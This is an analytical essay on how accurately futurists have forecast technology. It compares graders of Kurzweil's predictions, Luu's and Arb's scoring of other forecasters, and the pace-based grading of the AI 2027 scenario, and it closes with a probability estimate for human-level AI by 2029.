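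A higher score in 2029 would not by itself support either version. Armstrong noticed that most of the statements are "once true, always true", because a technology that has become common usually stays common or is replaced by something better. The share of such statements that has come true can therefore only rise, whoever wrote them. Someone who listed a hundred plausible inventions in 1999 and predicted them all for 2001 would score almost nothing in 2001, more in 2010 and more again in 2030, even with no sense of timing.

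The useful evidence is the length of each delay. If the lag is constant, the predictions for 2009 and for 2019 should both come true about ten years late. If progress runs at half the speed Kurzweil predicted, the 2009 predictions should be about ten years late and the 2019 ones about twenty. If some predictions come true three years late and others fifty, neither explanation is right, no matter how many eventually come true.

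### Where some of the predictions stand in 2026

In 2026, it is still too early to tell whether Kurzweil's predictions are coming true ten years late or at half the speed he expected. The world should now resemble his picture of 2016 in the first case and his picture of 2012 in the second. But some individual predictions already look closer to coming true than others.

Kurzweil wrote that people were "beginning to have relationships" with computer personalities, which could be lovers or teachers as well as carers and companions. This has come true, at least for companions. In a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, a third had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice (Gault, 2026, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*). The Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) at Elon University found that 27% of adult American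 internet users have social interactions with language models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

Whether these count as relationships is partly subjective. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high quality, but only 12% of those in Poland did, and "medium" was the most common answer in most countries. Kurzweil wrote only that people were "beginning" to have such relationships, so a third of young people is more than enough to fulfill his prediction. It came true before 2029, and long before 2039, the date the half-speed version implies.

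The prediction about speech is harder to grade. Kurzweil expected most interaction with computers to be through "gestures and two-way natural-language spoken communication". The reader who had proposed the 2020 round said that speech recognition, live captions and translation apps for ordinary conversation had become good only in the last few years, and that nobody could have foreseen this in 1999 by extrapolating from the methods of the time. By 2026 people can hold a fluent spoken conversation with a computer, but most still type and tap, so the prediction remains false unless a touchscreen swipe counts as a gesture.

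The delay here has little to do with the technology. Another reader observed in 2020 that most meetings and classes could have been online for about ten years, but people had not wanted them to be. This reader argued that it is easier to forecast what will become possible than what people will prefer or find worth the price. Someone in a shared office may never want to dictate, however accurate the software is. Kurzweil's curves might predict good speech recognition a few years too early, but they cannot predict when, or whether, people will change their habits.

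The predictions about virtual reality have aged badly. Headsets are on sale, but nobody sells a virtual environment that feels fully real to the touch, let alone one that people often prefer to being with a partner in the same room. Kurzweil also expected "virtual-experience software" to earn more than any other kind of art or entertainment. In the Gallup survey that Gault describes, 72% of the young people said they spent their time online scrolling through short posts and videos, mostly on TikTok and Instagram. This doesn't measure revenue, but if virtual experiences were about to become the main form of entertainment, the shift would be most likely to show among people of that age.

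"Three-dimensional nanotube lattices are now a prevalent form of computing circuitry" is still false too, though engineers have made some progress. Physics Today's *The carbon nanotube integrated circuit goes three dimensional* describes a 2017 laboratory prototype with more than two million nanotube transistors and over a million memory cells, stacked in layers above ordinary silicon circuits. Future Timeline's *Carbon nanotube transistors make the leap from lab to factory floor* (2020) reports that the devices had hardly left academic laboratories until June 2020, when researchers showed that commercial plants could make them quickly with their existing silicon equipment. The reader who wrote earlier that year that nanotube chips were "not even on the horizon" was a little too harsh, but processors sold in 2026 are still silicon. A constant lag would require nanotubes to become prevalent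 within three years, and chip makers rarely change their basic material that fast.

Kurzweil's forecast for life expectancy is even less likely to come true ten years late. He wrote that it would exceed one hundred years by 2019. No large country has reached even ninety, and passing one hundred by 2029 would require an enormous fall in death rates.

These cases were not chosen at random, so they cannot show what share of the 105 statements is true today. Nobody appears to have regraded the full list since 2020. These cases do suggest that the chapter's predictions are not all late by the same number of years, because AI companions have arrived while nanotube chips and artificial touch are still far from ordinary use. The anonymised 2020 grades are public, and anyone who repeats the exercise in 2029 could also record the year in which each statement came true.

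## Other graders and other forecasters, 2022 to 2026

Armstrong's percentages, 42% for the 2009 predictions and 24% for the 2019 ones, don't account for how hard the predictions were or how well other people would have done. He wrote in 2020 that he strongly suspected most people's 1999 predictions about 2019 would have been a lot worse, but he had no such predictions to grade.

A raw hit rate can put two forecasters in the wrong order if one makes easier predictions than the other. Suppose there are ten easy predictions, such as that computers will get faster, and ten bold ones, such as that most cars will drive themselves. Ann publishes the easy ones and gets nine right, or 90%. Ben publishes the bold ones and gets four right, or 40%. If both had published all twenty, Ann might have got nine easy ones and one bold one right, or 50%, and Ben might have got all ten easy ones and four bold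 ones right, or 70%.

One reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* suggested measuring how hard Kurzweil's predictions were by asking non-experts which of his new ones they believed, then waiting ten years to see whether he beat them. Another replied that agreeing with a prediction is much easier than thinking of it, just as most people can follow a proof they would never have found. In 1999 many people were already discussing nanotechnology, so a forecaster only had to decide whether it would succeed. Far fewer would have thought of computers in jewellery that form a network around the body, though that prediction turned out to be wrong.

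### Luu's 7%

In September 2022, the programmer Dan Luu published a comparison of well-known futurists in which he scored Kurzweil's predictions as 7% accurate. He graded a list on Wikipedia because Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil, had cited it in support of the 86% that Kurzweil gave himself. Kurzweil's 86% was for a different list, his own 147 predictions for 2009. The Wikipedia list has 67 entries, of which 41 concern 2019, 15 concern 2009 and the rest concern other dates, the earliest being 1985. Luu left out entries that he found undefined or could not check, and counted four of the remaining 59 as correct. Adding three doubtful entries as successes would raise the score to seven out of 62, or 11%.

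Luu required an entry to be true as written, on time and in every part. He failed "Massively parallel neural nets and genetic algorithms are in wide use" because of the "and". This rule lowers Kurzweil's score more here than it would on Armstrong's short statements, since many of the Wikipedia entries combine several claims. Luu was not entirely consistent about grading on wording. He failed a prediction about computers that make art partly because it was "not even close in spirit", but passed one about giving a computer spoken commands even though he thought it was also false in spirit.

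Kurzweil and Armstrong's volunteers graded the same chapter, so none of the gap between 86% and 42% comes from different predictions. The gap between 42% and 7% is harder to divide. If the volunteers had graded a list with Luu's mix of dates, and had treated the entries for other years like those for 2009, their score would have been about

0.61 × 24% + 0.39 × 42% ≈ 31%.

Luu also gave no credit for predictions that were only weakly true. Counting only the volunteers' "true" grades lowers the estimate to 0.61 × 12% + 0.39 × 27%, or about 18%.

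| Change | Score after the change | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's own grades for 2009 | 86% | – |
| Volunteers grade the same chapter | 42% | 44 |
| Luu's mix of dates | about 31% | 11 |
| Only "true" counts | about 18% | 13 |
| Luu's other rules and judgements | 7% | 11 |

By this estimate, about 11 of the 79 points between Kurzweil's score and Luu's come from grading different predictions, and the rest come from using different rules and graders. The estimate is rough because Wikipedia's editors may have picked predictions that were harder or easier than the book's average, but only a very unusual selection would change the conclusion.

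Luu's criticism of Kurzweil's method is more useful than his percentage. He argues that Kurzweil expects exponential growth almost everywhere and rounds figures up to fit that expectation. In 2001 Kurzweil wrote that life expectancy was growing by almost half a year every year, and that within ten years it would be growing by more than a year every year. Luu estimates the actual gain at 0.2 years per year in the United States and 0.3 worldwide, and finds that growth had been steady or slowing since 1950. By 2016 Kurzweil had moved the predicted date from 2011 to 2029, which Luu regards as a failure to learn from a wrong prediction.

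Luu makes a similar complaint about computer chips. Around 2000, engineers widely expected the rapid gains in speed to run into physical limits, and universities taught this to undergraduates. Luu says Kurzweil looked at the shape of the curve and ignored the mechanism behind it.

Luu also scored the physicist Michio Kaku at 3% and the business writer Patrick Dixon at 10%, so Kurzweil was about average among the futurists whose predictions were precise enough to grade. The software engineer Steve Yegge scored about 50% on nine predictions, most of them about the following five to ten years, and the economist Bryan Caplan had won all 23 of his bets. Luu chose Yegge and Caplan from memory because they had done well, so their records show that accurate forecasters exist but not how common they are.

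Caplan's perfect score is like Ann's 90%. He waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it. Luu points out that this method will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. But Luu doesn't think boldness excuses Kurzweil's low score, because the predictions Kurzweil got right were mostly dull. For example, he predicted that the world economy would not collapse and that cochlear implants, which were already spreading, would be widely used.

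### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

A few months before Luu, Holden Karnofsky had tried to build a comparison group without choosing people for their accuracy, in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* (2022). Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history, and sceptics asked how well earlier thinkers had predicted the future. He paid Arb Research to grade predictions by the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who are famous for their stories rather than their forecasts. One reader doubted that this removed the selection for accuracy, since a writer whose imagined future soon looked ridiculous might never have become so famous.

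Arb collected 475 files, covering about a third of the three authors' nonfiction, and searched them for predictions by software and by hand. Contractors gave each prediction 2 points if it was unambiguously right, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 0 if it was unambiguously wrong. They rated difficulty on a separate scale of 1 to 5: 1 if the prediction was already generally known, 2 if experts agreed on it, 3 if it was speculative but followed a trend, 4 if it went beyond the trend or was oddly detailed, and 5 if there was no trend to base it on. Most of the predictions had no date, so Arb gave them the average time horizon of the same author's dated ones.

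Karnofsky reports the results for predictions that looked at least 30 years ahead, leaving the ambiguous ones and near misses out of the percentages:

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Share right | Share right at difficulty 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 48% (10 of 21) |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 58% (14 of 24) |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 6% (1 of 17) |

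The difficulty score matters most for Heinlein. He is only 12 points behind Asimov overall, but he got just one difficult prediction right, and several of his successes were easy ones, such as predicting that nobody would invent time travel.

Clarke and Asimov did better on the predictions rated difficult than on the whole set, the opposite of what a good measure of difficulty should show. This could be chance, since so few predictions were rated difficult. But hindsight bias may also have raised the difficulty scores of the successes, because the scorers knew how each prediction had turned out and the label for the top score begins with "prescient", a word few people would use for a failed prediction.

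Arb's grades could be generous. Clarke wrote in 1986 that the descendants of factory robots would have more upscale jobs by 2019. Arb split the sentence by job and graded undersea explorers, construction workers, nuclear plant inspectors and crime fighters as right, and cybernetic companions as wrong. The evidence for crime fighters includes a bomb-disposal robot that police in Dallas used to kill a suspect, which falls short of a robot having a police job. Arb did offer critics $5 for every cell they persuaded it to change. One reader challenged the grade of "right" for Heinlein's prediction that a continent-wide radar net with an electronic brain would control all aircraft. Arb lowered the grade to "ambiguous", but the reader still thought the prediction was a complete miss.

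In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* (2022), Gavin Leech judged the three writers not great but not terrible. Karnofsky called their record "fine" and rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", considering him too aggressive but with some notable hits. He also cited a 2002 study that found about 45% of the forecasts in Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener's book *The Year 2000* accurate, and two other studies with rates of 76% and 37%. He thought people often get 40–50% of their interesting predictions right but look foolish because they present them with far too much confidence, and that the predictions may still be worth having.

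Luu objected that near misses should count as misses. Counting the whole middle category as wrong lowers Asimov to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%, though Luu accepts that all three would still be well ahead of the futurists he graded himself. His complaint about vagueness is more serious, because recalculating the scores can't fix it. Arb's scorers passed a prediction that something "may well" happen, and even a series of questions about what computers might do to professional sport. The person who collected Arb's data had already agreed with another critic that most of the entries were nothing like modern forecasting questions, which have clear answers.

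He also criticised Karnofsky for relying on Armstrong's totals, which are shares of all assessments rather than of predictions. Luu instead averaged the grades for each of the 105 statements about 2019. Three averages, or about 3%, rounded to "true", compared with 12% of the assessments. But averaging pulls grades towards the middle of the scale. If 25 of 29 assessors call a statement true and four call it false, the mean is 1.55, which rounds to "weakly true". The same effect reduces "false" from about half of the assessments to 32 of the 105 statements. Luu's 3% correctly counts the statements that assessors almost unanimously judged true, but it's too strict as a measure of Kurzweil's accuracy.

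Neither man scored Kurzweil on Arb's scale. The nearest equivalent is to drop the three grades between "true" and "false", which gives Kurzweil 46% for 2009 and about 19% for 2019. His ten-year predictions did about as well as Asimov's and Clarke's did over thirty years or more, but his twenty-year predictions did much worse than even Heinlein's. Part of that difference must be because Kurzweil named a year, which he could miss, while most of the other three's predictions had no deadline.

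Karnofsky's larger argument was that modern forecasts of AI deserve more trust than the writers' casual guesses, because researchers spent thousands of hours on them and stated their uncertainty as probabilities. Luu answered that stating a probability does not help if it is based on a guess. He pointed to a model Karnofsky had cited of when AI might transform the economy. The model's probability that this would happen this century ranged from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing became, and Luu thought nobody with deep knowledge of chips had estimated that fall in price. Karnofsky's fallback argument was that forecasts of AI are right often enough to take seriously even if they are only as good as Asimov's. Luu's recount does little to weaken that argument.

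### Cheaper graders and a measure of pace

Arb's project took about eight person-weeks, which is too much work to repeat for every well-known forecaster. Jonny Spicer of the organisation Sage tried to automate the work with language models, and asked in *Who's track record of AI predictions would you like to see evaluated?* (2025) whom he should grade next. He had tested the method on a newspaper article by Asimov in which Arb had found 14 predictions. *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* explains that ten predictions from the model matched Arb's, and seven of the ten received the same correctness score. But Spicer had adjusted his instructions to bring the scores closer to Arb's, so the model would probably agree less often on a new text. He did not ask it to score difficulty, which he expected to be harder.

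Spicer's *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) does include difficulty ratings. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of Armstrong's assessors in 2020, wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021 as a year-by-year story of AI progress. Spicer extracted 35 predictions for 2022 to 2024 from it and spent about an hour grading them on Arb's scales. He judged 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong. The share he judged fully right fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of 16 for 2024.

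Multiplying each correctness score by its difficulty gives a number from 0 to 10, and Kokotajlo averaged 3.37 to Asimov's 2.50. Spicer warned that this comparison is unfair, because Asimov was looking 36 years ahead on average and Kokotajlo at most three. The predictions that impressed Spicer most included Kokotajlo's estimate that the largest training run in 2024 would use about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. Kokotajlo also predicted that the hype about AI would start to fade that year, which Spicer counted among the worst misses.

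When Spicer had the language model o3-mini do the grading for 2022 and 2023, its correctness scores differed from his by an average of 0.75 points on a scale of two points. Marking every prediction right would have produced an average difference of about 0.47, according to his table for those years. The model also confidently graded a prediction for 2030. It could not search the web and its knowledge ended in October 2023, so newer models with a search tool should do much better.

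Kokotajlo later co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates coding and then rapidly surpasses humans during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures the pace of events relative to the scenario. If something takes a year instead of the predicted six months, its pace is 50%. The overall pace across the quantitative predictions was about 65%. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the actual score reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

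A measured pace of progress can be used to revise a forecast date. The scenario had the rapid phase starting in January 2027, 21 months after it was published. At 0.65 times the predicted pace, those 21 months become about 32, which moves the start to the end of 2027. The authors moved it further, to mid-2028, to allow for slower growth in computing power and staff. Armstrong's grades can't be used to revise dates this way, because "false" covers both a technology that is two years late and one that will never arrive.

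These forecasters were grading themselves, as Kurzweil did, but they chose a less flattering figure than they could have. The mean of the individual predictions would have been 75% and the median 84%. They rejected both because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power and would have dominated the result. Their verdict that most of the qualitative predictions were on pace is weaker evidence, since it depends on their own reading of phrases such as "frequently updated".

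### Human-level AI by 2029

Kurzweil's most important forecast, that AI will reach human intelligence by 2029, is still open. He gave that date in 2005 and again in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), although he has changed his date for life expectancy.

In December 2026, Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 looks far more plausible than it did when Armstrong's volunteers graded his other predictions. AI systems have proved famous conjectures that mathematicians had been unable to prove for generations, and they often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They still do much ordinary paid work worse than a human professional. Whether AI reaches human level by 2029 depends partly on the definition, since a machine could pass for a person in conversation, as Kurzweil's bet with Kapor requires, long before it could do every job. Other forecasters now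 give similar dates. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of coding was 2029, and that of Eli Lifland, a colleague at the AI Futures Project, was the early 2030s.

Kurzweil's record can supply a starting probability for his 2029 forecast, but the direct evidence should soon outweigh it. Someone who knew only that 24% of the grades for 2019 were favourable might give the forecast a 24% chance, or odds of about 0.32 to 1. If they then judged the AI of 2026 to be ten times as likely in a world where the forecast comes true as in one where it fails, the odds would rise to 3.2 to 1, or 76%. Starting from the 42% for 2009 would give 88%. If they judged the AI of 2026 to be only three times as likely, the 24% would rise to 49%. The factors of ten and three are invented, but in this example the judgement about today's AI matters more than the choice between Kurzweil's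 two scores.

The starting figure is doubtful anyway, because many of the 2019 predictions depended on what people would buy and use, while the 2029 forecast is about what a machine will be able to do. Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein, the three writers Arb graded, all did better on predictions purely about technological capability (73%, 51% and 41% respectively) than they did overall. This favours Kurzweil's 2029 forecast a little, although he was wrong about at least one capability, a fully convincing artificial sense of touch.

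Kurzweil's record is a better guide to how he will judge the result, because he graded his own predictions for 2009 generously. If he announces in 2029 that AI has reached human level, his announcement will be weak evidence until someone else has tested the claim.
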